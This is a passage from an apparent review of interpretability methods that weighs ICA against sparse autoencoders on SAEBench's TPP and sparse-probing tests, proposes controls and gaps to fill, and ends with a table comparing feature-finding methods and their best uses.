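Liu and Han warn against relying on TPP alone. They cite *Are sparse autoencoder benchmarks reliable?*, a 2026 audit of SAEBench in which David Chanin cautions that TPP can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings, so they treat the test as one diagnostic among several. This matters because ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs is on TPP. If different settings could change the ranking, the safest conclusion is that a few ICA components can have a selective effect on probes, not that they are better than SAE latents.

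Shi and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't prove a method has recovered a network's features, citing near-random SAEs from Korznikov and colleagues that scored well. If this also applies to sparse probing, ICA could be "competitive with SAEs" on that test without finding the right directions.

But the test does distinguish between some methods, since PCA and ITDA do clearly worse on it. The best control would be a random rotation of the same whitened activations. It would have the same number of components as ICA, the same exact reconstruction and the same split into two sides, but no search for non-Gaussian directions. If ICA beat it by a wide margin, that search would explain the difference. The earlier control with a randomised copy of the model would also be useful here.

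How ICA compares with SAEs also depends on which SAEs are used. SAEBench includes seven types of SAE, each trained at three widths and six levels of sparsity, for a total of 126 combinations for one layer. A result against a few public SAEs could therefore change with another width or sparsity.

Liu and Han developed the ICA pipeline and ran the comparisons themselves. There don't seem to be independent replications yet, which is unsurprising for a paper from June 2026. Liu and Han have released the code and the fitted components, so an outside group could rerun both benchmarks without fitting anything. Adding the random rotation and the Matryoshka SAEs to the TPP comparison would address the two largest gaps.

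No benchmark has compared how well ICA, SAEs and labelled directions steer the text a model writes. TPP changes the activations but measures the effect on probes. Labelled directions would be the stronger baseline for ICA in a steering test, because the difference of means steered better than SAE latents in AxBench.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mostly on whether labels exist and how many features the researcher needs:

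| Method | Labels needed | Directions | Main assumptions | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit ICA | None, or a few to aim the search | One per search | The feature is far from Gaussian and nearly independent of the others | A quick look for one feature in a layer without an SAE |
| Full ICA | None | At most $d$ | Features are non-Gaussian, nearly independent and no more numerous than dimensions | A first survey of a layer |
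| PCA | None | At most $d$ | Important directions have high variance and are perpendicular | Whitening, and removing low-variance directions |
| SAE | None | Any number, usually many more than $d$ | A few directions add up to each activation | A detailed catalogue that includes rare features |
| Matryoshka SAE | None | Nested dictionaries of several sizes | As for SAEs, with general features in the inner dictionaries | General and specific features together, with less absorption |
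| ITDA | None | As many as the error threshold requires | Stored activations are good building blocks for new ones | Very large models |
| Difference of means | Yes | One per concept | The two groups differ on average only in the concept | Steering |
| Logistic regression | Yes | One per concept | A linear boundary separates the two groups | Detection |
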